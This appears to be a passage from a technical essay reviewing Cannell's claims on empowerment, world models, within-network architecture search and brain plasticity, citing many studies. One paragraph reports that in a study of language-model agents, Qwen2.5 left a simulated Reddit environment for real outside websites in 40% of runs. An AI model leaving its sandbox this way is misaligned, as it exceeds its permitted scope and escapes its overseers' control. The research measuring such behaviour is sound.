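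Cannell treats curiosity as a step towards empowerment, arguing that better prediction generally leads to better control. The untried piano keys fit this view well, but the film fits only if it teaches the agent something it can use elsewhere. The two objectives conflict more seriously over irreversible risks, such as going through the door that may lock behind the agent. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death as a state in which all actions have the same effect, so that empowerment there is zero. This gives an agent that maximises empowerment a strong reason to avoid deadly risks, which it would not get from a reward for surprise.

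### High scores without much control

Because the original formula uses the agent's own observations, an agent can score well by feeding its output back to itself. For example, a text-based agent can use the "echo" command, which most computers have and which prints whatever the user types. With 30 possible characters, a line of 100 characters gives the agent about 491 bits of empowerment, even though it has changed nothing except the screen. A robot with a camera could get a milder version by standing in front of a mirror. Measuring the agent's influence on the state of the world instead removes most of the problem, but a real agent has to infer that state from what it observes, so the measure is only as good as the agent's understanding.

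Looking further ahead takes much more computation, since the number of action sequences multiplies with every step. It can also make the result useless. On the five-by-five grid, no cell is more than eight steps from any other, so an agent that looks eight steps ahead can reach all 25 cells from wherever it stands, and its empowerment is 4.64 bits everywhere. Empowerment also evens out in any finite, deterministic world where the agent can always get back to where it was. This is a problem for Cannell's claim that one path suits nearly every goal, because the claim depends on a very long horizon. With a horizon that long, empowerment distinguishes between positions only where some moves are irreversible. Many real-world moves are, so the measure would still give some guidance, but it would mostly steer the agent away from permanent losses.

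The formula also counts actions that no agent could work out. If an account has a password of eight letters or digits, only one of about 2.8 trillion possible entries opens it. Typing that entry is still a possible sequence of actions, so the formula counts everything behind the login page as reachable, and an agent gains hardly anything on this measure by learning the password. Turner and colleagues' definition of POWER has the same flaw in their example of the lottery counter.

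### Empowerment in language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used a different measure that largely avoids the password problem. They studied language models that act over many turns, for example by clicking through a website. An agent's "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between the action it actually takes and the state of its environment at a random later time, averaged over the situations it encounters. An agent that always picks the same action scores zero, even if it has a thousand options.

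To estimate this from text, they trained a network to pick out the later observation that followed a given situation from a set that also included observations from other runs. The network did this with and without knowing the agent's action, and the difference between its scores gives the estimate. In two small games where the researchers could calculate the true values directly, the rank correlation between the estimates and those values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 would mean that both were in the same order.

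More capable agents generally had higher effective empowerment. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They also compared four models on simulated websites, and effective empowerment and task reward had a rank correlation of at least 0.83 on three of the four kinds of site.

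In one variation on the website tests, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before starting its task. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid details scored an average of 0.27 bits, and entering invalid ones scored −0.09 bits. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error, but the difference is in the expected direction. The researchers suggest using jumps in this score to detect when an agent gains access to something, without listing every dangerous action in advance.

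The failures closely resemble the echo problem. In a shop customer service test where no model completed more than 7% of the tasks, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones because they kept making up invalid commands. These produced a wide variety of error messages, and the method counted that variety as influence. On a simulated copy of the discussion site Reddit, the model Qwen2.5 left the test environment for real outside websites in 40% of its runs, which raised its score even as it failed its tasks.

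Nobody trained these agents to maximise empowerment. The researchers start from an earlier result, that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on average reward if rewards are spread evenly over all states. That assumption resembles the even treatment of goals in the power-seeking theorems. The correlations are therefore evidence that models that are better at their assigned tasks also have more influence over their surroundings. They don't show that the models want that influence, since a model that wanted only to finish its task could score just as well.

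### Does ideal intelligence maximise empowerment by itself?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that an ideally intelligent agent ends up maximising empowerment just by learning to act well.

They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI needs infinite computation, so researchers also study Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions from a mixture of candidate policies instead of searching through every possible future. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI's objective for the gap between that mixture and the optimal policy. They then show that the same gap appears in the formula for variational empowerment, an approximation for cases where exact empowerment is too hard to compute:

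variational empowerment = mutual information − gap

As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero and the approximation reaches its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that universal AI maximises empowerment.

Closing the gap makes the approximation equal to the mutual information available where the agent already is, but gives the agent no reason to go where there is more. The agent therefore doesn't seek empowerment in the sense that matters for Cannell. For example, an agent that has learned perfectly that its reward is in the corner of the grid has a gap of zero, but it stays where two-step empowerment is at most 2.58 bits, when it could have 3.70 bits a few cells away. The gap term is also an addition to the original Self-AIXI objective, which gives it a weight of zero. The proof assumes unlimited computing power and an agent that already includes the true environment among its hypotheses,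 and the paper has no experiments.

Hayashi and Takahashi make a good narrower point. If two regions offer the same reward, an agent that cares only about reward may be indifferent between them, while an agent with a drive for empowerment prefers the one that gives it more control. The second agent would seek power even when power brought no extra reward, but only because someone built that drive into it.

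### Why capable agents need a model of their world

There is a better case that all capable agents need to predict. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a world model encoded in its policy, whatever its architecture and training. They use "world model" to mean estimates of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. Others use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), for example, mentions video generators and learned simulators as well as models of how an environment changes.

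The proof extracts the estimates by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a machine starts 70% of the time when the agent presses a switch. The agent can either commit to pressing it ten times and getting at most k starts, or commit to pressing it ten times and getting more than k. A competent agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards. An observer who sees only where the choice changes can tell that the machine starts roughly 70% of the time. Longer goals give a finer answer:

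error ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

P is the true probability, n is the number of subgoals in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. An agent that succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one on goals with 101 subgoals must know a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. If it can handle 10,001 subgoals, it must know the same probability to within 0.01.

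The guarantee is weak for rare events. For a result with a probability of 0.001, the agent with 101 subgoals could be wrong by 0.006, which is six times the probability. It could achieve most of its goals without knowing how often a rare accident happens. There is no guarantee for agents with only immediate goals. An agent whose only goal is to start the machine now needs only to pick the better of two switches, and its choice doesn't reveal how reliable either one is.

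Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more data could handle longer goals, and the average error in the extracted model fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the goal length. This held even though the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

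The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never chooses at random. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops both assumptions and requires only good average performance. The paper also shows that agents that see only part of their environment need memory. For example, suppose an agent passes a lamp that is red or green, then reaches a door that looks the same either way. The door opens 90% of the time after a red lamp and 10% of the time after a green one. If both colours are equally common, an agent that forgets the lamp's colour can correctly predict whether the door will open only half the time, while one that remembers it can be right 90% of the time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem similarly and requires the agent to handle only goals that combine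 two different subgoals.

None of these theorems constrains an agent's goal. In the proofs the goal is an input, and the agent counts as general because it can pursue whichever goal it receives. An accurate model of a machine is as useful to a saboteur as to a repairer. Richens and colleagues treat the model, the goal and the policy as separate. A planner works out a policy from a model and a goal, and an observer who knows the model and the policy can try to infer the goal. That inference would be pointless if every agent with a good model had the same goal.

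If anything, an agent's goals shape its model of the world rather than the reverse. Nayebi emphasises that an agent needs to represent only the distinctions its tasks test. If the colour of the lamp never affects the door or anything else relevant to the agent's tasks, the agent can forget the colour and do just as well. Two capable agents with very different tasks could therefore have rather different models of the same building.

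### The recipe developers use

The theorems describe what a capable agent contains, regardless of how it was trained. An agent that learned from reward alone would also end up with a world model if it became general enough, so developers don't strictly have to train systems to predict, but for language models they nearly always do. In 2025 and 2026, the best-known ones, including OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek's models, have gone through the same two broad stages. First, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human-written text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that human raters or other models rate highly, and answers that pass automated checks, such as code that passes its tests. Companies publish little about their largest models, so the details may vary more than this outline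 suggests.

Systems other than language models vary more. Dreamer, a family of agents that play games and control robots, learns an explicit world model from its own experience and practises inside it. Other agents learn their behaviour without a separate model.

Language models aren't usually trained with empowerment or curiosity as objectives. Human text probably provides much of what these objectives would otherwise provide. A network trained on thousands of working programs doesn't begin reinforcement learning with random keystrokes, so some of its first attempts succeed and earn a reward it can learn from. This counts against Cannell's claim that strong intelligence needs empowerment as a bootstrapping goal, at least for systems that learn from people. He could reply that the people who wrote the text had those drives, and that the network benefits from what they found out.

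It is hard to say how much developers agree on next-word prediction out of necessity. They read the same papers, hire each other's staff and train on much of the same web text. Once next-word prediction had worked for one company, the others had good reason to copy it instead of spending similar sums on something untested. Five companies using the same method are therefore much weaker evidence that it is necessary than five independent discoveries would be.

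Prediction has a practical advantage in training efficiency. A text of a thousand words gives a network about a thousand corrections, whereas a pass-or-fail mark on an answer of the same length carries at most one bit. That explains why developers put prediction first, but it doesn't show that prediction is necessary as a training objective. To show that, someone would have to make serious attempts with other objectives at a similar scale and fail, and few developers have had a reason to fund such attempts.

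Even if the recipe were the only one that worked, Byrnes's point about reward functions would still apply to its second stage. One company can train a pretrained network by rewarding code that passes tests, and another can train the same network by rewarding replies that keep customers talking.

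## How wiring is searched during and between training runs

Cannell's premise about architecture depends on the idea that learning can change a network's wiring as well as the strength of its connections. He calls this dynamic architectural search, though "within-network architecture search" is more precise because it happens inside one network during training.

Cannell gives the technical argument in the footnotes to *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. He writes that the most general neural network is a large, sparse recurrent one, in which most of the possible connections are missing. The pattern of connections specifies the circuit, and with the right pattern such a network can imitate any other design, including a brain or an ordinary computer processor. The remaining prior is a coarse pattern, such as which regions connect to which, and Cannell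 considers it obvious that learning can change that too.

A weight of zero has the same effect as a missing connection. A large network therefore contains a huge number of smaller circuits, one for each way of setting some weights to zero. Training changes all the weights at once, each in the direction that reduces the error, rather than trying these circuits one at a time. Useful connections grow, and the rest stay small or shrink. The connections that end up large enough to matter are the network's effective wiring.

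A small calculation shows how this can favour one circuit over another. Suppose a signal of 1 can reach an output by two routes, and the output should also be 1. If each route is a single connection and the starting weights are 0.04 and 0.01, training raises both by the same amount and they finish at about 0.52 and 0.49. Now suppose each route has two connections in a row, so its strength is the product of their weights. The first route starts with two weights of 0.2 and the second with two of 0.1, which gives the same starting strengths of 0.04 and 0.01. Training now changes each weight in proportion to the other weight in its route, so the stronger route grows faster, and the strengths finish at 0.80 and 0.20. The first route finishes stronger because it happened to start with larger weights, although either route could have produced the output alone.

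### A convolution inside a general layer

Image recognition is a good test of this idea because engineers already know that convolutional wiring works well for it, so researchers can check whether a more general network learns the same wiring.

A fully connected layer that turns a 32 by 32 image into a 32 by 32 output has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights, because every input pixel connects to every output position. In a convolution with a 3 by 3 filter that treats everything beyond the edge of the image as zero, each of the 900 interior outputs uses nine pixels, each of the 120 outputs along the edges uses six, and each of the four corners uses four. The total is 8,100 + 720 + 16 = 8,836 connections, which share nine weights because the filter is the same everywhere.

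The convolution is therefore a fully connected layer with two restrictions. Locality sets more than 99% of the weights to zero, and weight sharing makes the remaining 8,836 repeat the same nine values. The general layer can represent every such convolution exactly, because each is one possible setting of its weights, but training may not find that setting.

One reason is limited data. Suppose the correct rule is a convolution plus some random noise, the pixels are independent of each other, and the layer learns by least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to points. If each output has p adjustable weights and there are N training images, errors in the fitted weights add this much, on average, to the error that the noise makes unavoidable:

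extra error = noise variance × p / (N − p − 1)

With weight sharing, every position in every image helps to fit the same nine values, so N is about 1,024 times larger.

| Layer | Weights to learn | Extra error with 2,048 images | Extra error with 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,024 per output | 100% of the noise | 1.0% |
| Local | 9 per output | 0.44% | 0.009% |
| Local and shared | 9 in total | 0.0004% | 0.00001% |

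All three layers can represent the rule perfectly, but with 2,048 images the fully connected layer has an error twice the unavoidable minimum. With fewer than 1,024 images, the data wouldn't determine its weights. The restrictions become almost unnecessary with enough data, and Cannell's premise depends on having that much.

The table probably overstates the benefit of weight sharing, because neighbouring pixels in real images are similar, so the positions in one image don't amount to 1,024 separate examples. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) compares networks that process the same small patches and differ only in weight sharing. It shows that such correlations can reduce the advantage of sharing.

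### Whether fully connected networks learn to convolve

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, ran a direct test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their convolutional network classified about 72% of new pictures correctly. A fully connected network large enough to contain it reached only 55% to 58%.

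They then copied the convolutional network into the fully connected one, removed the restrictions and continued training. Accuracy rose, whereas it would have fallen if the good solution had been unstable. Even a copy of an untrained convolutional network reached about 62.5% accuracy once trained. A copy made after about 20 passes through the training data became more accurate than the fully trained convolutional network. The wiring also stayed mostly local. On the researchers' measure, long-range connections never made up more than 8% of the total size of the weights, compared with about 97% in the ordinary fully connected network.

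So the general network contains good wiring that training can keep and improve, but training from the usual random start misses it. Learning was free to abandon the initial pattern, yet that pattern still largely determined how well the network did. Whether learning can change the prior is therefore a separate question from whether the prior matters, though Cannell treats them together.

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, measured the two restrictions separately. He took a shallow network with one convolutional layer and a deep one with eight, each followed by two fully connected layers. For each he built a version without weight sharing and another without locality either. After 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

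| Connections | Shallow network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Local and shared | 87.1% | 89.8% |
| Local only | 85.9% | 86.1% |
| Fully connected | 78.6% | 63.6% |
| Fully connected, with a penalty on connections | 85.2% | Not reported |

In both networks, locality accounts for about 86% of the gap between full connection and convolution. Locality is roughly the kind of coarse pattern that Cannell reduces the prior to, so the part of the prior he keeps accounts for most of the gap.

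Neyshabur wanted the shallow, fully connected network to discover locality on its own. At each step his method moves every weight slightly towards zero and deletes any that fall below a threshold, so a connection survives only if training on the data pushes its weight away from zero more strongly than the penalty pulls it back. This closed most of the gap, as the last row of the table shows, and the surviving connections in the first layer mostly joined an output to pixels close together. The method uses no information about which pixels are neighbours, so the network learned locality from the data. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would leave its accuracy unchanged, whereas a convolutional network depends on their arrangement.

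The fully connected network made this discovery starting from 256 million weights, while the deep convolutional network scored higher with 1.45 million. The penalty is also a prior, since it favours solutions with few connections. Neyshabur had moved part of the prior from the architecture to the learning algorithm, which is not on Cannell's list of factors.

Neyshabur didn't try to learn weight sharing, and his theory suggests why it is harder. His bound on a network's errors on new data depends on how much information it takes to describe the network. In the 3 by 3 example, nine values of 16 bits take 144 bits. But if the pattern of sharing were arbitrary, recording which of the nine values each of the 8,836 connections uses would take about 28,000 more bits. A convolution avoids this because a short rule assigns the values, but simply encouraging weights to become equal doesn't produce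 such a rule.

In one artificial setting, a network did learn something like a convolution with no penalty at all. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, generated 28 by 28 images of two kinds that differed in how quickly the picture varied from place to place. A fully connected network with 100 units in its middle layer learned to tell them apart with over 98% accuracy. About half of the units came to respond to one small region each, while the others learned wave patterns that covered the whole image. The researchers measured how local a unit was with the inverse participation ratio:

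IPR = Σw⁴ / (Σw²)²

The sums run over all of the unit's weights. A unit that uses a single pixel scores 1, one that uses nine pixels equally scores 1/9, and one that uses all 784 equally scores 1/784.

Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the same network on blurrier images, which had the same correlation between every pair of pixels as the originals but no sharp edges. Accuracy fell only slightly, yet the local units disappeared. The edges, which involve patterns among more than two pixels at a time, had produced the local wiring. The architecture and training objective stayed the same, so this result supports Cannell's emphasis on data.

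In further runs, the local units spread out over the whole input when there were about as many units as pixels, and they resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. However, these runs used 100,000 examples per pixel, or 40 million for 20 by 20 images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) derives equations for the early stages of localization in a single unit and notes that artificial networks don't always learn local filters.

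### Small networks inside large ones

If training selects a small circuit inside a large network, researchers should be able to extract that circuit and discard the rest. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tried this with a fully connected network of 266,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. They trained the network, deleted the smallest weights (about 20% of the total), and reset the others to their original random values. Then they repeated the procedure on the remaining network.

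As weights were removed, the networks at first learned faster than the full one. With 21% of the weights left, the network reached its best result on held-out data in 38% fewer steps. With only 3.6% left, it still did about as well as the original. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 improved more, learning up to 3.5 times as fast and scoring up to 3.5 percentage points higher. Frankle and Carbin called these small networks winning tickets.

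They also kept the connections of a winning ticket but gave it new random starting weights. At 21% of the full network's size, the original ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as this control and was half a percentage point more accurate. The ticket's success therefore depends on its particular starting weights as well as its wiring, much as the winning route in the earlier calculation depended on its lucky start. In some of the convolutional networks, moderate pruning helped even with new starting weights, so the wiring seems to contribute something on its own.

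Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that ordinary training finds a subnetwork with good starting weights and trains it, and that large networks learn more easily because they contain more candidates. This conjecture, which they described as untested, is close to Cannell's mechanism. Their procedure identifies the small network only after the large one has finished training. It shows that the small network would have been enough, but the large network may still have needed its other connections to train successfully.

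Later work found that in larger networks, researchers usually had to reset the surviving weights to values from early in training rather than their initial values, which suggests that a winning ticket partly forms during training. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the hypothesis as well supported, but lists efficiency and scalability among the open problems and notes that the field has no agreed experimental setting.

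Repeated pruning can also uncover locality. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) examines fully connected image networks whose surviving connections cluster in small regions, even without a penalty like Neyshabur's. Pruning still favours small networks, so this isn't quite ordinary training either.

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) searched over a network's wiring without training its weights. Each connection kept its random starting weight and had a separate score, which training adjusted. The network used only the highest-scoring connections in each layer, such as the top 30%. A connection's score rose when its signal would push the next unit in a direction that reduced the error. Training also updated the scores of connections that were switched off, so they could return later.

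The researchers tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using an image network called Wide ResNet-50. The best selection of 20.6 million random connections classified 73.3% of the pictures correctly, the same as ResNet-34, a smaller standard network with 21.8 million trained weights. Training all 69 million weights in Wide ResNet-50 in the ordinary way gave 78.1%. The accuracy of the selected random connections fell to about 68% when the researchers drew the weights from a bell curve instead of giving all the weights in a layer the same size and a random sign.

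Ramanujan and colleagues explain the result by the number of possible subnetworks. Suppose there are ten trillion subnetworks and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of performing as well as a good trained network. If the chances were independent, the probability that none of them worked would be about 0.005%. Real subnetworks share most of their connections, so the chances aren't independent. The argument also addresses only whether a good subnetwork exists, not how long it takes to find one.

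*Slot Machines* (2021) describes a related method, in which training selects a value for each connection from several fixed random ones. A network for recognizing handwritten digits reached 97.0% accuracy with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight.

These experiments strongly support Cannell's general idea, because they show that choosing among fixed connections can achieve much of what people normally credit to adjusting weights. But the ImageNet networks were convolutional before the search began. Their designers had given them locality, weight sharing and dozens of layers, so the search did not have to find them.

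### Rewiring during training

Some methods keep a network sparse throughout training. They start with a random selection of the possible connections, then periodically remove the weakest and add the same number elsewhere. These methods are closer to Cannell's description than the lottery-ticket experiments are, because the connections change while the network is learning.

The rule for adding connections makes a large difference to how soon training finds useful wiring. Suppose the layer in the convolution example keeps 10% of its possible connections, or about 105,000, and replaces 30% of those in each round. If the program adds the 31,000 or so new connections at random, only about 265 will fall within the right 3 by 3 neighbourhoods, so many more rounds may pass before local wiring dominates. Other methods, which add connections where the error signal is strongest, can find useful wiring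 sooner, but the program must then also calculate the signal for missing connections, which offsets some of the computation saved by leaving them out.

Sparse evolutionary training, an early method that regrows connections at random, reached 74.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the results that Neyshabur collected. His ordinary shallow, fully connected network reached 78.6%, but the two networks also differed in size and training, so the gap may not be due to the methods alone.

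*Dynamic Architectural Optimization of Artificial Neural Networks* (Maile, 2023) uses the term "structural learning" for methods that learn an architecture and its weights together. Some of these methods also add new units during training, so the network can grow beyond its initial connections. Maile agrees with Cannell that structures such as convolutions are only special cases of more general ones, but stresses that their constraints make learning easier.

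Hardware has slowed the adoption of scattered connections. Most developers train networks on graphics processors, which multiply large, full blocks of numbers quickly. Cannell points out that these chips handle sparsity poorly. Sparsity in large blocks suits them better, and many large language models, including DeepSeek's, use it.

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many separate modules, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each piece of text and sends the text to the few with the highest scores. If a layer has 256 experts and uses eight at a time, there are about 410 trillion combinations. The router learns together with the experts. If an expert's output reduces the error, the router becomes more likely to choose that expert for similar text.

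An early advantage can grow here too, because an expert that receives more text at the start improves faster, which leads the router to send it even more. Developers usually add a correction that spreads the text more evenly, because otherwise a few experts may process nearly all of it. Routing is a search over wiring, and it can choose a different route for every word. However, the experts in a layer typically have the same internal design, and people choose their number, size and position before training starts, so the search covers only combinations of modules within that plan.

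### Searching between training runs

Engineers also search for architectures by training one network, measuring how well it does and using the result to choose the next. When a program makes these choices, researchers call the process neural architecture search. Each full test requires a training run, so a program can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Eight possible operations at each of 14 positions, for example, give about 4.4 trillion candidates. Many programs save time by training one large network that contains all the candidates and then comparing its parts.

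In 2019 and 2020, researchers compared architectures found by several of these programs with ones picked at random from the same set of options and trained just as carefully. The random picks often did about as well. Ramanujan and colleagues mention related work in which even networks with randomly generated wiring between their modules achieved competitive results.

A likely reason is that the candidates were good to begin with. Suppose their accuracies follow a bell curve with a mean of 94% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of ten random picks will then average about 94.5%, and the best of a thousand about 95.0%. Testing a hundred times as many candidates gains half a point, which small differences in training can easily hide.

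The finding that a random architecture does as well as an optimised one shows that the arrangement of good parts matters less than researchers had hoped. It doesn't show how much it matters to have those parts, because the programs searched only among arrangements of parts that people had already found to work. Neyshabur noted in 2020 that the leading programs took convolution as a ready-made part and couldn't produce it from scratch. The finding therefore gives only limited support to Cannell's view that architecture isn't very constraining.

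In 2025 and 2026, researchers began giving more of this work to AI systems. A language-model agent can propose a change, write the code, train a small network and use the result to plan its next attempt. It can try anything it can program, rather than choosing from a fixed list of parts. But it learned about architectures from human papers and code, so if its designs resemble human ones, that is only weak evidence for Cannell's view that physical limits lead every designer to the same architecture.

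Designs by people and by agents face the same problem, which is that success in a small test may not last at a larger scale. Researchers predict performance at larger scales with a scaling law, a fitted formula for how error falls as a network gets more parameters, data or computation. One common form is:

error = a + b × C^(−c)

C is the amount of computation, measured here in multiples of the amount used in the smallest test, and researchers fit the numbers a, b and c to each architecture. Suppose architecture A has an error of 2 + 1.00 × C^(−0.10), and architecture B has an error of 2 + 1.05 × C^(−0.12).

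| Computation | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 2.79 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 2.63 | 2.60 |

Anyone who ran only the cheapest test would reject B, which is the better choice at a hundred times the computation.

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public procedure for comparing a new language-model architecture with an established one. Researchers test both at five levels of computation, the largest 100 times the smallest, and fit a scaling law to the results. They then train models with a billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, and on 10 billion more in longer passages. They compare models only at the end of each training stage, because the ranking can reverse as training updates become smaller.

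Wang and colleagues use the existing designs Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 as baselines. Both use full attention, which looks back over all the earlier text, in only one layer out of every four. The other three take less computation. In those layers, OLMo3 uses attention that covers only recent text, while Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet layers, which carry a compressed memory forward. The similarity between the designs may partly reflect copying, as may the widespread use of next-word prediction. Outsiders can't easily check because companies rarely publish which ideas they tried and abandoned, as Wang and colleagues complain.

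All of these searches rank architectures by prediction error or task score. Two architectures that tie on such a measure could still produce agents with different final goals, and the search would rank them equally.

### What changing the weights cannot alter

Learning can remove a connection by setting its weight to zero, but it can't use a connection or a layer that the architecture doesn't provide. Suppose each unit can compute any function of two inputs. After three layers, an output can depend on at most eight of the network's original inputs. No choice of weights lets such a network tell whether an even number of 16 switches are on, because the answer depends on every switch, but adding a fourth layer makes it possible.

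A network needs fewer layers when its units take more inputs, and in theory a wide, shallow network can approximate any function. According to Maile, a network with a structure suited to its task often needs less storage and training to do this. A shallow solution may therefore be impractical even where one is possible.

Cannell's recurrent network largely avoids the problem because it can send activity through the same connections repeatedly. But he admits that in a single pass, a standard transformer can only learn functions that fit within its layers, usually about 100 or fewer. He compares this to a person having only a few seconds to think. Letting the model write down intermediate steps and read them back adds a kind of loop, which Cannell expected to help but thought would remain much weaker than true recurrence.

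Memory has a similar limit. If an architecture compresses all its earlier input into 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each, it can retain at most 16,000 bits. Training can improve what it stores, but can't make it reproduce every random sequence of 20,000 bits. A transformer that keeps an entry for each earlier input doesn't have this limit, though it needs more storage as the text gets longer. Cannell's mechanism therefore applies best to a network that already has enough connections and memory, and some way to repeat its computations. In today's systems, engineers decide most of these features before training begins.

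## Evidence from brains

Genes lay out a brain's regions, the main connections between them and the rules by which connections change, much as engineers do for an artificial network. Cannell thinks the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, runs much the same learning algorithm everywhere. If so, a patch that normally learns to process sound should learn to process images when it receives signals from the eyes.

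### Sending visual signals to auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested this idea in the late 1980s by changing the input to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets without operating on the cortex itself. Signals from the eyes and ears normally reach the cortex through separate relays in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. According to the review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, the researchers destroyed part of the midbrain where many fibres from the eyes normally end, and cut the fibres that carry sound to the auditory relay. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory relay, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

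In the adult animals, patches of auditory cortex responded to edges at particular angles, as patches of visual cortex do. The horizontal connections in the tissue had also come to resemble those of visual cortex. New data had changed the circuit as well as its activity, which is close to what Cannell means by learning that searches over wiring.

Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) then tested whether the ferrets could use these signals. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. When the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay on the rewired side, the ferrets still gave the response they had learned for lights when a light appeared on the opposite side. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets could no longer reliably detect those lights, though they still detected sounds. The ferrets could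 also tell fine stripes from coarser ones through the rewired pathway, but their vision was less sharp than through the normal one.

### Blind people who navigate by echoes

Some blind people find their way around by clicking with their tongues and listening to the echoes. Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011), in *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation*, scanned two men who do this every day. One, aged 43, had lost both eyes at 13 months. He could tell from recordings alone when a pole was about 3 degrees off centre. The other, aged 27, had lost his sight at age 14. For him to tell, the pole had to be about 9 degrees off centre when he made the clicks himself and about 22 degrees when he listened to recordings.

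In the scanner, the men heard clicks recorded outdoors near a tree, a car or a lamp post, and matching recordings without the echoes. The echoes increased activity in the part of the brain that contains the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first arrive, but made no detectable difference in the auditory cortex. Two sighted men of similar ages listened to the same recordings, and the echoes made no detectable difference anywhere in their brains.

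With only two echolocators, the experiment can't separate the effects of blindness from those of years of practice. The sighted men also couldn't recognise any objects in the recordings, so the difference might come from perceiving an object at all. A scan shows that a region is active, not that the person needs it for the task. The ferret experiments are stronger in this respect, because the animals lost the ability when the tissue was destroyed.

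### The case against reorganisation

Neuroscientists often describe such cases as reorganisation, meaning that a region takes on a new function. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that this never happens, even early in life. To count as reorganisation, they say, a region must receive a new input and perform a computation that it doesn't perform in a normal brain, and both changes must matter for behaviour.

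Makin and Krakauer accept that the ferrets' auditory cortex received a new input and developed a new response to edges. But the behavioural test mainly required the animals to detect a light, which doesn't depend on sorting edges by angle. The striped patterns required more than detection, but they didn't test angles either. Makin and Krakauer conclude that auditory cortex used a general signal-detection ability on an unusual input. Sur's group had similarly suggested that the first cortical areas for each sense perform much the same operations whatever the input. Even the input may not be wholly new, since *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* describes visual responses in the auditory cortex of ferrets that had not been rewired.

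Deaf cats provide a clearer example of a region keeping its function while its input changes. In one experiment, three deaf cats were better than three hearing cats at locating things far out to the side and at detecting movement. The researchers cooled small areas of cortex to switch them off temporarily. Cooling an area of auditory cortex that normally locates sounds removed the deaf cats' advantage in locating things by sight, but cooling the primary auditory cortex did not. In a related experiment, cooling a visual area left both deaf and hearing cats unable to locate things by sight, so auditory cortex had not replaced visual cortex.

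Makin and Krakauer also point to children, some as old as 12, who were blind from birth until surgeons removed their dense cataracts. The children could see something immediately after surgery and even experienced a common visual illusion, in which converging lines make one bar look longer than another. If their visual cortex had become auditory or tactile, it should have had trouble processing sight. The children may have had a little vision before surgery, but fish also form working visual circuits without any neural activity during development.

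### Replies from research on blindness

The best reply concerns tasks that seem unrelated to vision. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* that the visual cortex of people born blind responds more strongly to meaningful words and complicated sentences than to simpler speech. It also responds to the difficulty of arithmetic problems. The same tasks don't activate visual cortex in sighted people. An area that handles shapes by sight could plausibly handle them by touch, but its response to grammar is harder to explain that way.

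Makin and Krakauer think these experiments leave too many other explanations open, and there is little evidence that blind people need their visual cortex for language. In one study, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled blind readers' errors in Braille, but such pulses can spread to other regions. Xiao and colleagues accept the three conditions as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense. They doubt that stronger responses to existing inputs can explain the language results, but don't claim that anyone has conclusively shown new computations.

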